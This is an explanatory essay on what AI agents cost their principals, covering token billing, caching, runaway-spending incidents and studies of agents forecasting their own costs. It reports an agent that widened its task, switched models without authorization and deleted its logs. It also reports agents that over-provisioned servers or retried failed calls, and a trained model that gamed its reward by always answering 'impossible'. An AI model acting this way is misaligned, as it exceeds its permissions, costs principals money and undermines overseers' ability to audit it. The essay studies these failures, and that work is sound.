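# Should AI agents be trained to track and limit the costs they impose on their principals?

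## What agents cost and who pays

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching the web, running code, editing files or placing orders. The agent's principal, the person or organization it acts for, pays for the computing the model uses and for anything the agent buys or rents. Developers could train agents to track this spending and keep it in proportion to the task, or they could set limits in the surrounding software instead. The choice between these approaches depends on how much an agent's work costs and who pays for it.

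### The loop and the people around it

Suppose a bookshop asks an agent to find out why its website charges the wrong postage. The program that surrounds the model, called the harness, builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools and the shop's request. The model reads the prompt as tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. Providers measure usage in tokens and usually bill by them. The model reasons and then makes a tool call, which is a request to an outside program, such as a search of the site's files for "postage". The harness runs the search, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The model reads all of it, reasons again, and either makes another tool call or writes its answer. Each pass through this loop is called a turn. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in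 Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where it continues until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call, which can take hundreds of calls.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, defines principals as those whose instructions the model should heed and for whom it should act. Two kinds matter for the bill. An operator is a company or individual that builds a product on the model, and a user is whoever interacts with that product. They may be the same person. Anthropic is also a principal, but it sells the tokens and so receives the money.

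In the bookshop's case, a web agency might be the operator and the shopkeeper the user. The model's provider bills the agency for tokens. If the agent rents a server to test its repair and charges it to the shop's cloud account, the shop pays for that. Whether the shop also pays for the tokens depends on its contract with the agency. Under a flat monthly fee, the agency pays for them. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that flat fees work for chatbots, because a typical user consumes a predictable amount, but suit agents badly, because an agent can use a large number of tokens on a simple problem. Under metered pricing the risk moves to the shop, which then pays for failed runs as well as successful ones. So the costs an agent imposes on its principals may fall on two parties who want different things. A shopkeeper on a flat fee has every reason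 to want a thorough job, while the agency has to pay for the extra tokens it takes.

### Adding up a run

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, a study of whether agents can estimate their own costs, distinguish two budgets. The internal budget is what the agent may spend on its own computation, mainly tokens. The external budget is what it may commit through its actions, such as money, time or stock. Both enter the cost of a run:

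C = Σₖ (p·Iₖ + q·Oₖ + fₖ + aₖ)

The sum runs over the turns k. At turn k, the model reads Iₖ input tokens at a price of p each and writes Oₖ output tokens, including reasoning, at a price of q each. The term fₖ is the fee for any tool call made at that turn, and aₖ is any cost the agent's action commits the principal to.

Most of these quantities have a published price. In late 2026 Anthropic's *Pricing* listed $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, one of its larger models. A web search cost one cent, plus the price of the tokens needed to read the results. In Anthropic's example, an hour-long coding session with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens cost 58 cents: 20 cents for input, 30 cents for output and 8 cents for hosting the session.

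No price list covers aₖ, because a rented server or a pallet of books costs whatever the agent agrees to pay. One bad order can cost more than a year of tokens. This cost may not even reduce to a single number. In a simulated supply chain that Lin and colleagues built, the agent manages stock over 24 weeks within limits on money, time and warehouse space. Holding more stock raises revenue but fills the warehouse, and borrowing provides cash now but creates repayments later. Adding these effects into one total requires exchange rates that only the principal can set, such as the dollar value of a week's delay.

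### Why long runs get expensive

The session that costs 58 cents is a short one. Codex sends every request complete in itself, so the whole history of the run travels to the model again at each turn. If each turn adds t tokens, turn k reads about k·t of them, and a run of n turns reads

t + 2t + … + nt = t·n(n+1)/2

tokens in total. Dadhich (2026), in *Agentic Context Management*, derives this sum on behalf of Maximem, a company that sells software for keeping the history short. The arithmetic holds whoever does it. With 2,000 tokens added per turn, seven turns are enough to read more than 50,000 tokens. Fifty turns read 2.55 million, and 100 turns read 10.1 million. Twice the work brings almost four times the reading.

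If a provider charged $4 per million input tokens, input would cost $10.20 for the 50-turn run and $40.40 for the 100-turn run. If the model wrote 500 of the 2,000 tokens added at each turn, output at $20 per million tokens would add $0.50 to the shorter run and $1 to the longer one.

Caching lowers these figures. The provider stores its processed form of a prompt and charges less when the next request begins with exactly the same text. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price, and reading it back costs 0.1, 0.05 or 0.025 times the ordinary price, depending on the model. The table applies two of those discounts to the example, assuming that all reread text is in the cache.

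| Length of run | Input tokens read | No caching | Cached reads at 0.1 | Cached reads at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 turns | 2.55 million | $10.20 | $1.48 | $0.99 |
| 100 turns | 10.1 million | $40.40 | $4.96 | $2.98 |

Bolin notes that with cache hits the work of running the model grows linearly with the length of the conversation. The bill still includes a quadratic term, though at a lower price, because the provider charges for every cached token each time the model rereads it. If the provider charges a tenth of the input price for cached tokens, the cost of rereading overtakes the cost of storing new material after turn 26. At a fortieth, this happens only after turn 101.

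The discount is also easy to lose. The stored text expires five minutes after the start of the last request that used it, so it would expire during a six-minute test. At turn 50 of the example, the provider would then charge 50 cents to process and store 100,000 tokens again, instead of about five cents to reuse them at the 0.1 rate. Changing the list of tools during a run has the same effect.

Measurements agree with the arithmetic. Bai and colleagues ran eight models, most of them from 2025, on 500 real software problems and found that agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code. Input accounted for most of the cost, even with caching. They divided Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs into phases and found that rereading cached text was the largest expense in every phase, from setup to final summary. That model gets the 0.1 rate, so rereading should make up a smaller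 share of the cost on newer models with deeper discounts.

Reading something large early in a run therefore adds to the cost of every later turn. Anthropic estimates a long documentation page at 25,000 tokens and charges no separate fee for fetching it. An agent that fetches such a page at turn 10 of a 100-turn run will read it again at each of the 90 remaining turns, for a total of 2.25 million tokens. In the example, those tokens cost $9 without caching and about $1 with cached reads at 0.1 times the normal price. *TokenCast* (2026), a method for forecasting an agent's token use while it works, accounts for this by modeling how growth in one part of a run raises the price of every later call. The same mechanism makes runaway loops expensive, because each repetition of a failing step adds to the history that the agent reads again on later turns.

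Harnesses can shorten the history. Codex, for example, replaces it with a condensed version once it passes a set length. Holding each turn to 20,000 tokens would cut the tokens read in the 100-turn run from 10.1 million to at most 2 million. But the condensed version may leave out something the agent needs later. Dadhich cites a case in which condensing 18,282 tokens into 122 in one step lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 57.1%, which was worse than giving the model no history.

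None of these sums includes the time the shopkeeper spends explaining the task, answering the agent's questions, approving its purchases, checking the result and sometimes undoing it. If the shopkeeper's time is worth $60 an hour, one question that takes five minutes to read and answer costs $5, about as much as the entire 100-turn run with cached reads at 0.1. Invoices leave this out. Anthropic, for example, charges 8 cents an hour to host an agent's session, but not for the time the agent spends waiting for a person's reply or approval. An agent that asks ten such questions to avoid a few dollars of searching will look frugal on the invoice but take 50 minutes of the shopkeeper's time.

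### What "cost control" can mean

Whether agents should track and limit their costs is three separate questions: whether they should know what a run costs, obey a stated limit, and be thrifty when nobody has stated one.

An agent can track some costs simply by reading a meter. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap reusable software, each run has ten hours and 5 million tokens, and the agent can check at any moment how much remains. Lin and colleagues use the term "budget awareness" for the harder ability to estimate, during a task, how much more it will cost and whether the agent can still finish it. The estimate need not come from the model itself. *TokenCast* makes its forecasts from the record of the run, without querying a language model.

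Obeying a stated limit is part of an agent's conduct. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) gives an example from AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps. The prompt sets a token budget, and after each step the agent is told how many tokens it has left. Before the next step, it must state how many it intends to use and keep to that number.

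An agent can stay within a token budget and still run up a larger bill than its principal expects, because the budget may not weight tokens the way the provider prices them. The AppWorld prompt counts only the agent's own output, so reading the 25,000-token documentation page would use none of the budget, however much it added to the principal's bill. *Agent in a Bottle* counts input as well. It treats an output token as two fresh input tokens and a cached token as a tenth of one. Those weights are closer to real prices, though on Anthropic's price list output costs five times as much as input.

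Like most people who hand over a task, the bookshop never said how much the repair was worth. A $40 investigation was too much if the fault turns out to be a misplaced decimal point, but cheap if the shop is losing $500 a day in refunds. A thrifty agent has to infer the value of the repair from the situation and practice proportionality, which here means keeping its spending reasonable relative to what the result is worth to the principal.

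An agent can predict its costs, stay within a limit or avoid waste without doing the other two. It might forecast its costs exactly and ignore the forecast. It might stay under a limit of 5 million tokens but use 4.9 million to correct a spelling mistake. It might also save many tokens by habitually opening only the relevant part of each file, without ever counting them.

Developers have four options. The most ambitious is to train agents to be thrifty, so that they weigh each expense against the value of the task even when nobody has mentioned money. A narrower option is to train them only to plan within and obey a budget that the principal states.

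Another approach keeps cost out of training and leaves limits to outside software, ideally a hard cap that stops the run whatever the model decides. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalog of 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, records that operators sometimes use step counters for this purpose. However, a step counter limits turns rather than spending, and in the example above the agent reads a hundred times as much on turn 100 as on turn 1. Under the last approach, the agent does the job as well as it can, and the principal manages the bill by choosing which model to use, how much to pay for it and which jobs to hand over.

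## How an agent's spending gets out of hand

Agents overspend in ways that range from opening the same file too many times to running up a $50,000 bill in under an hour. In most documented cases, the agent was still working on its principal's task, and nobody was comparing the cost with the value of the result.

### Retrying a step that keeps failing

When a tool returns an error, the agent can try again, try something else or stop. Trying again is often right, because many faults are temporary, such as a busy website or a dropped connection. If the fault is permanent, each new attempt costs at least as much as the last and cannot succeed. The more retries fail, the more likely the fault is permanent. Suppose that after the first error the fault is equally likely to be temporary or permanent, and that a temporary fault has a one in two chance of clearing at each retry. After five failed retries,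 the chance that the fault is temporary is 1 in 33, and after ten it is about 1 in 1,000.

*AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google Cloud's security firm Mandiant, describes an agent that was assigned to reconcile anomalies in a global financial-services company's accounting ledger. The agent came upon a corrupted null value (an entry that marks missing data), and the tool it called to format the record failed. It then tried repeatedly to force a correction, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour at a cost of about $50,000. Because the agent could write directly to the company's billing databases, its attempts also disrupted live transactions. No attacker was involved. Churchill (2026) retells the case in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*.

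Each call cost a little over $3, which would not have alarmed anyone. But the agent made at least four calls every second and spent more than $800 a minute. An accountant who also kept retrying the correction might have made a dozen attempts in that hour, for about $40.

Churchill, whose company runs its own agents, argues that an agent should stop and alert a person when it meets an error it cannot resolve. At this speed, the agent has to recognize such an error within seconds. A cap of 200 calls would have limited the bill to about $700 even if the agent never noticed anything wrong.

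### Going over the same files again

Most waste is less dramatic, and the best measurements of it come from the study by Bai and colleagues. They had eight models attempt 500 software problems four times each, for 16,000 runs in all. The problems came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark with tests that show whether a repair works. Because each model repeated each problem, the researchers could compare its cheap and expensive runs on the same job.

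On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. At the extreme, two runs of one task differed thirtyfold in tokens. A bookshop could therefore give an agent the same repair request on two days and pay double on the second. The most expensive problem took about 7 million more tokens on average than the cheapest, and expensive problems also varied the most from run to run.

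Bai and colleagues ranked each set of four runs by cost and found that accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then leveled off. But the agent reopened or re-edited files much more often in the more expensive runs. In the models that used the most tokens, such as Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4, about half of all file actions repeated an earlier action on the same file. This was true even on the 230 problems that every model solved.

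Each time an agent reopens a file, it adds another copy to the history that the model rereads at every turn. Five unnecessary views of a 5,000-token file add 25,000 tokens, as much as the long documentation page in the earlier example.

Some of this repetition is sensible, since a careful programmer also looks at a file again after changing it. Bai and colleagues call the repeats only potentially redundant. The leveling-off also doesn't prove that the extra tokens were useless. A run may become expensive because the agent misread the problem at the start, and it may need the extra work to do as well as a run that started better. The comparison cannot show what would have happened if someone had stopped the expensive runs early.

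The 100 problems that every model failed give clearer evidence, because the spending on them produced no working repair. Models generally used more tokens on these problems than on the ones every model solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and about 2 million for Kimi K2. At $4 per million input tokens, 2 million tokens cost $8 without caching, or 80 cents as cached reads at a tenth of the price. Bai and colleagues think models probably use the extra tokens because they cannot reliably recognize a task they can't solve, so they keep exploring and retrying.

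That explanation is inferred from token counts, but the gap between models was measured directly. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5 on average, and the models ranked in roughly the same order by token use on the problems they all solved and the problems they all failed. The tasks and the surrounding software were the same, so the difference must lie in the models. This suggests that developers can influence how much an agent spends by how they build and train it, though the study doesn't show whether any of them had tried. Companies have since moved on to newer models, so the amounts may have changed.

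### Renting more than the job needs

The agents in the benchmark runs could waste only computation, but an agent with access to a cloud account can also waste its principal's money on servers.

DN42 is a hobby network whose members practice running the kind of equipment the internet runs on. On May 9, 2026, an agent asked the network's administrators to register it, saying its user wanted an index of the network. It had until the following week, when its key to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, would expire. Lan Tian (2026), in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, tells the story from the members' side, and InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes what the agent rented.

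The agent chose five servers, each with 48 virtual processors and a network connection of 22.5 gigabits per second, along with extra services to spread the load. It then applied its template, the file that specifies what AWS should set up, several times, which duplicated all of it. Its principal noticed a day later, when a charge of $6,531.30 reached their card. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of DN42 estimated that a server costing $5 a month would have been enough.

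The agent had planned to scan at 20 gigabits per second, with spare capacity in case something failed. Two of its five servers would have been enough, one to reach that speed and one as the spare. The target was also far too high for a network of mostly small rented machines. Spare capacity is good practice for a bank's website, and the agent seems to have applied the same standard to a hobbyist's index. It had the deadline but apparently no figure for what the index was worth.

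This kind of excess is harder for an agent to notice while it works than a failing tool. AWS supplied every server the agent asked for, so there was no string of error messages to warn it. To notice the problem, the agent would have had to compare the size of its order with the size of the job. Checking the bill would not have helped much, since AWS billing data can lag by up to 24 hours, according to InfoQ. The agent would have had to work out the cost itself by multiplying the hourly prices by the number of servers. Rented servers also keep costing money until someone shuts them down, even if the agent has stopped working.

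The people involved disagreed about the remedy. The agent's principal concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". InfoQ blames a credential that let the agent rent anything without a spending limit. DN42's members banned the agent and decided to let only real people take part.

### Agents that make work for other agents

Some harnesses let an agent pass parts of its task to further agents, each with its own history and its own bill. This can save time when the parts are independent. But if the new agents can also delegate, the numbers grow quickly. When each agent starts b others and the process runs for d generations, the total is

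1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ

With five new agents per agent and four generations, that comes to 781 agents, although none of them started more than five.

*OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that an OpenAI Codex agent started 826 child tasks from one prompt on July 10, 2026. The prompt asked it to validate a user interface, but the agent expanded the job to include the servers behind the interface, the login system, auditing and release work. It also switched to a newer model without authorization and deleted most of its logs. The estimated cost was $78,000. The account is second-hand and the cost is an estimate, so this is weaker evidence than the DN42 case, where the chat logs and the charge are on record.

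If the figures are right, the average child task cost about $94, which is not an absurd price for a piece of software work. The total was excessive because there were too many tasks and the job had widened. Even if each child agent had kept to a sensible budget, the total could still have run to tens of thousands of dollars.

Agents can also keep each other busy without any delegation. Galileo Research (2026) summarizes a study in which twenty AI researchers interacted with a group of agents for fourteen days. In one of the study's ten types of failure, two agents fell into a conversation loop, much like two automatic out-of-office replies answering each other. Every message prompts another reply, and each reply is cheap and looks reasonable on its own.

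Outsiders can provoke waste too, by giving an agent pointless work or by stealing the credentials it pays with.

### Payment that refills itself

A prepaid balance normally works as a crude limit, because the agent stops when the money runs out and somebody has to decide whether the work is worth more money. If the balance refills automatically, the agent can keep spending without anyone making that decision.

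A weekend of coding with an agent cost Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, $1,000. He found out when he checked his phone while out to dinner. He had set his balance to refill by $1,000 whenever it ran out. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent* that many of Maxio's staff have spending limits and need approval to exceed them, but Jenkins had no such limit.

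He blamed part of the cost on the agent's mistakes and part on using more powerful models than the work required. He also described approving one suggestion after another until the project had become something he did not want. Even if the agent proposed each step, he agreed to it, so he was partly responsible for the waste. He called the sum "pretty annoying" for one weekend but said the benefits of AI outweighed such losses.

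Jenkins has since sent simpler tasks to cheaper models and tried a tool that makes an agent answer in short, blunt sentences. He estimates that the tool cuts token use by 70%. His estimate may hold for a chat, but most of an agent's bill is for input. In the earlier example of a 100-turn run with cached reads at a tenth of the price, cutting the agent's output by 70% would lower the bill by only about a quarter.

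Large organizations can lose money this way even without a refilling card, because the person who sets an agent to work rarely sees the invoice. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* that Amazon spent $1.8 million on a coding project with Claude, and that nobody noticed for nearly five months. That is roughly $12,000 a day, which would have stopped the bookshop within hours.

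### How often it happens

These cases show that agents overspend and how it happens, but they provide little evidence of how often, because people tend to publish the bills that are large or funny. They are unlikely to write about a repair that cost $9 and should have cost $5. Companies also have reasons to keep their losses quiet, and some, as at Amazon, may not know about them for months.

Longer lists of incidents don't show how often agents' spending gets out of hand either. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data-security company Cyera, includes 30 incidents in which agents took a system offline or disrupted a physical service, some of them through runaway loops. The 63 budget overruns in *Token Budgets* are more relevant. But neither count can be compared with the number of runs that went well, so we can't tell from them whether one run in a thousand gets out of hand or one in ten million.

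Lichtenberg cites a survey by WitnessAI, which sells software for governing companies' use of AI. It found that 68% of US companies had at least some AI initiatives run over budget in the past year, and a third said this happened mostly or always. These figures don't show how often agents overspend, because the question covered AI of every kind and a company with fifty projects counts toward the 68% if one of them ran over. Going over budget also doesn't necessarily mean that money was wasted. Uber reportedly used up its 2026 budget for AI coding within four months, which could mean that its agents were wasteful or that its engineers found them more useful than planned.

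The missing rate of runaway sessions matters because it determines how much they add to the average bill. If one in 100,000 sessions like the 58-cent coding session in Anthropic's price list ended in a $50,000 bill, runaways would add 50 cents to the average cost of a session, nearly doubling it. If it were one in 10 million, they would add half a cent, and repeated file views would be a bigger concern for principals. Providers' billing records could help establish the rate if someone also judged what each run should have cost.

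### Whether the agent can give a warning

A principal would need such statistics less if the agent could warn that a particular job was likely to be expensive. Bai and colleagues tested whether agents could do this on the same 500 problems. They let each agent inspect the code and run preliminary commands, as it would for a real repair, but told it to estimate its token use instead of fixing anything. They asked for a breakdown by stage and provided a worked example. Each model made three independent predictions per problem.

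The predictions contained some information, but not much. The highest correlation with actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates of its output tokens, which means that even the best estimates accounted for only about 15% of the variation. Input tokens, which make up most of the bill, were harder to predict for every model except Kimi K2, whose input estimates had a correlation of 0.38.

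Every model's estimates were also too low, and they fell furthest short on the most expensive jobs. The estimates for input stayed within a narrow range even when actual use ran into the millions. A principal therefore can't correct them by doubling each one, as they could if the error were constant.

Asking an agent for a cost estimate also costs money, because the agent has to examine the task before it can answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent about a third as much on the estimate as on the task itself, and GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% as much. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the task.

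Human estimates of a task's difficulty don't reliably predict how many tokens an agent will use. Experts rated the problems by how long a professional developer would need, and their ratings correlated only modestly with token use (a rank correlation of 0.32). Of the problems they expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

Bai and colleagues conclude that an agent's estimate could still serve as a rough alarm, prompting a request for approval before a job that looks expensive. This would have done little for the financial-services company, because its agent would have made the estimate before reaching the corrupted record. An agent that revises its forecast during the run could account for such surprises, and Lin and colleagues set out to measure this ability in *BAGEN*.

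## How well agents forecast their own spending

A principal needs a warning while most of the budget is still left. *BAGEN* (Lin et al., June 2026) tested whether five models could give one. Until most of the budget was gone, the models usually predicted that they would finish using little of it.

### Recording a run and replaying it

Asking an agent for an estimate at every turn uses tokens, which changes the total it is trying to predict. Lin and colleagues avoid this by collecting the estimates after the task is over. The agent first carries out the task without a budget while the software logs the cost of every turn and the final outcome. The researchers then show the same model the log up to the end of turn 1, then up to the end of turn 2, and so on through the second-to-last turn.

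At each stop, the model receives the budget and the amount the run has used so far. It must either give a range for the remaining cost or answer "impossible", meaning the task can no longer succeed within the budget. Researchers can check the answer against the log of what happened next. A ten-turn repair of the bookshop's website would yield nine forecasts, and the fourth would draw only on the agent's first four turns.

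In a pilot study, all five models' opening estimates were too low more often than too high, and their later estimates for the same run often differed from the first, so one estimate at the start is not enough. Giving a range instead of a single number also lets a model express its uncertainty.

The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 Instant and Qwen3-235B in four environments. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets, and a wrong push can be impossible to undo. Search-R1 poses questions that take several searches to answer. The other two were software repairs from SWE-bench and the simulated supply chain described earlier, the only environment with an external budget. Each model completed 128 runs per environment, or 64 for the repairs. The supply chain has no natural point of success, so the researchers set cash targets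 and limits that half of the runs met.

### Scoring a forecast

For runs that succeeded, the score rewards a range that contains the true remaining cost and is also narrow. If the true cost is R and the model gives the range from L to H, the score is

S = max(0, 1 − (H − L)/R) if L ≤ R ≤ H, and S = 0 otherwise.

Suppose a run has 1,000 tokens left. A range of 800 to 1,200 contains the true figure and is 400 tokens wide, so it scores 1 − 400/1,000 = 0.6. A range of 100 to 1,050 also contains it but is 950 tokens wide, so it scores 0.05. A range of 500 to 900 is 400 tokens wide but doesn't contain the true figure, so it scores 0. The model also scores 0 if it answers "impossible" on a run that succeeded.

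The score treats all misses alike, although a principal would usually prefer an estimate that is too high to one that is too low. Lin and colleagues therefore also count how often the models guess too high and how often too low. Failed runs have no completion cost to predict, so for those they check only whether the model said "impossible".

### Optimism that lasts too long

Gemini's ranges contained the true figure 50.2% of the time in the supply chain environment, the highest rate for any model in any environment. On software repairs, the models' rates were between 6.5% and 44.3%.

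A principal who chooses the most capable model can't assume that it will also forecast its costs most accurately. On the search questions, Opus succeeded most often, at 75.8%, but its ranges contained the true cost only 23.1% of the time, compared with 36.5% for Sonnet. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between success and forecasting, which would explain only about 12% of the variation. They apply the figure to the ranges in one place and to judgments of feasibility in another, but the link is weak in both cases.

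In all 20 pairings, and at every stage of the run, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. Within an environment, the weaker models' forecasts tended to be more optimistic than the stronger models'.

In failed runs, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. A principal with a $10 budget who relied on the model to warn of failure would typically have spent about $8 before getting a warning.

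Some of this optimism may have been reasonable. Lin and colleagues treat success as impossible at every stage of a failed run, but an agent that went wrong at turn 8 may have had a good chance of succeeding at turn 3. *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of agents on long search tasks, found that they often abandon one line of search and start another. Low confidence midway through a run is therefore a weak predictor of the outcome, and the signals for success and failure separate clearly only near the end.

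But agents are also overconfident about finished work, where they have no future steps to predict. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge finished repairs by agents built on the same model. On average, Gemini 3 Pro gave its repairs a 77% chance of being correct, but only 22% were. Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a run to 17% three-quarters of the way through. It fell about as much on runs that went on to succeed, so a principal who stopped work when the agent grew doubtful would have lost some successful runs too.

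### Stopping when the agent predicts failure

Even poor forecasts can save money if the principal acts on them. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each run had stopped the first time the model output "impossible". Depending on the model, this would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Between 2.2% and 6.6% of forecasts were false aborts, meaning the model output "impossible" on a task that would have succeeded.

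The savings can be this large despite the late warnings because one "impossible" is enough to end the run, even if the model would have changed its mind a turn later. Results varied widely between environments:

| Environment | Tokens saved on failed runs | Forecasts that were false aborts |
|---|---|---|
| Search questions | 0–19% | 0–1.2% |
| Sokoban | 11–48% | 0–1.5% |
| Software repairs | 7–51% | 0% |
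| Supply chain | 42–91% | 3.9–14.8% |

Software repair is the most encouraging case because the models saved tokens with no false aborts. Most search runs were so short that they ended before the model raised an alarm. The supply chain runs had the largest savings but also nearly all the false aborts.

The false-abort rates are shares of forecasts rather than runs, and a run gets a new forecast at every turn. If each forecast on a good run had an independent 2.2% chance of ending it, ten forecasts would end about a fifth of good runs. The measured drop in the success rate was much smaller, which suggests that the false alarms clustered in a few runs.

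The published false-abort rates may also be too low. For the supply chain, Lin and colleagues appear to divide by all the forecasts, about ten for each of the 128 runs. Half of those runs missed their targets, so they could not produce a false abort. Dividing by only the forecasts from successful runs would double the rates, to nearly 30% for Qwen3-235B.

The savings also leave out the cost of the forecasts. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, include it in a break-even rule. Let g be the share of running costs that early stopping avoids, m the cost of monitoring as a share of the same total, and r the share of successful runs stopped by mistake. The cost per success changes by a factor of

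(1 − g + m)/(1 − r),

so early stopping pays only if g is greater than m + r.

Large models often fail this test because they are expensive to consult. When Claude Opus 5 monitored another model's software repairs, it avoided 16% of the running costs, but its own fees added 44.9% and it stopped 4.3% of the runs that would have succeeded. The cost per success rose by about 35%. GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model than those in *BAGEN*, monitored its own runs on the same repairs and raised the cost per success by 8.4%. It broke even on a second, harder set.

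Liang and colleagues did better with small monitoring models trained on records of finished runs. Each check reads only the agent's last three steps and costs about a fortieth of a cent. On GPT-5.6 Luna's runs in the first set of repairs, the monitor lowered the cost per success by 4.5% and stopped 1% of the runs that would have succeeded. On the harder set, it lowered the cost per success by 24% but stopped 28% of the runs that would have succeeded, although the researchers had set its threshold to stop no more than 5%. Cost per success leaves out the value of repairs left undone, so the saving would not make up for an unfinished repair at a bookshop losing $500 a day in refunds.

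### Training a model to forecast

Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to forecast costs in Sokoban. They first used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples with correct answers, and then reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a program rewards the good ones.

Before training, the model was right only 25.5% of the time about whether a run could still succeed, when always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. After training on 794 supervised examples, it was right about 90% of the time. The researchers conclude that the model already had the ability and needed to learn how to express it, but it may also have learned to recognize Sokoban games that can no longer succeed.

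Estimating token use proved harder. The model's ranges contained the true figure 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after both stages, when the middle of the range was typically off by 28%. A model can raise the share of ranges that contain the true figure just by making them wider. Training the model on ranges that extended 1,000 tokens either side of the true figure raised that share to about 90% or more. But a range that wide covers most of the 2,500-token budget, so it gives the principal very little information.

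Without the supervised examples, reinforcement learning collapsed, and the model answered "impossible" every time. The reward helps explain why. A correct "impossible" earned 0.2 points, while a perfect range earned 1.8. Half the test cases were impossible, so always giving that answer earned 0.1 points on average. The untrained model earned only 0.021 because its ranges rarely contained the true cost. Always answering "impossible" was therefore an easy way to raise its score, and the model never produced enough good ranges to learn that they earned more. The supervised examples prevented this collapse.

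The skill also transferred poorly. Models trained on Sokoban and tested on search questions, or the reverse, kept only 17% to 36% of the reward they had earned on the original task. In two of the three tests, none of their ranges contained the true cost, so they earned all their remaining reward by correctly answering "impossible". Training directly on software repairs hardly worked either. Only about half of the model's answers were in the required form, and none of its ranges contained the true cost.

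A developer therefore can't train an agent to forecast costs on one kind of task and expect it to forecast them on others. The agent seems to learn what that kind of task usually costs. A general forecasting skill would probably require training on many kinds of work, and the developer would still have to test it on work the agent had not seen. These experiments don't rule out such a skill, since they used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and one training environment at a time. A large model trained on thousands of varied tasks might learn more general signs of trouble, such as a test that keeps failing after every change.

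Training can at least make an agent more realistic about its chances of success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded an agent for stating a confidence that matched the outcome of its task. In a text-based household simulation, the typical gap between its confidence and its actual success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent learned to recognize from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

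According to *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a predictor that uses only information about the task can match many systems that monitor the agent's work. Given one random successful run and one random failed run from SWE-bench, it rates the successful run as more likely to succeed 84% of the time. This can help a principal decide whether to give an agent a job, but not when to stop it, because the predictor can't show that the current attempt has gone wrong and that a fresh start would be cheaper.

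### Newer models and forecasts from outside

*BAGEN* is a limited guide to agents in use today. The models made their forecasts on replays, so nothing depended on their answers and they couldn't change what they did. They ran with little or no reasoning, which may have hurt their estimates. The token counts also leave out the history that the model rereads, which makes up much of the cost of a long run.

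The models tested are no longer current. Anthropic released several models after Opus 4.7 and then launched Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). More capable models may forecast better, but task success is only weakly linked to forecast accuracy, so this can't be assumed.

*TokenCast* later tested a partly newer group of models, including GPT-5.4. It counts all the input and output that the provider records, including reread history. The models gave ranges that were supposed to contain the true cost 90% of the time, but did so 52.7% of the time for forecasts made at the start of a task and 77% for those made during the run. The ranges from *TokenCast*'s own forecasting program, which learns from records of earlier runs, contained the true cost 82% and 91% of the time, respectively.

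Part of the difference is that the models' ranges were too narrow. At the start they were about 354,000 tokens wide on average, less than half the width of the program's. The program also made better use of what happened during the run. On software repairs, GPT-5.4's opening estimates were off by 152,000 tokens on average, close to the program's 144,000. Once work was under way, the program's average error fell to 80,000 tokens, while GPT-5.4's fell only to 126,000.

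The program has trouble with unfamiliar work too. On a new type of task, its error during the run was 47% larger than that of the agents' own forecasts, but 15% smaller once it had 20 examples of the new type. A company that runs the same kind of repair every day could easily collect 20 examples, but an agent facing a one-off request would have none.

### Showing the agent a running count

Agents might spend more sensibly if they could see how much they had used. The best-known evidence comes from a Google-led study, *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Its Budget Tracker shows a web-search agent, after every tool call, how many calls it has made and how many remain. The agent also receives advice at the start on how to search when the budget is ample or nearly gone. With the tracker, accuracy rose by about one to three percentage points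 for three models on three sets of hard questions.

The most striking comparison involves Gemini 2.5 Pro. "Limit" in the table is the number of times the agent may call each of its two tools.

| Agent | Limit | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| Without tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

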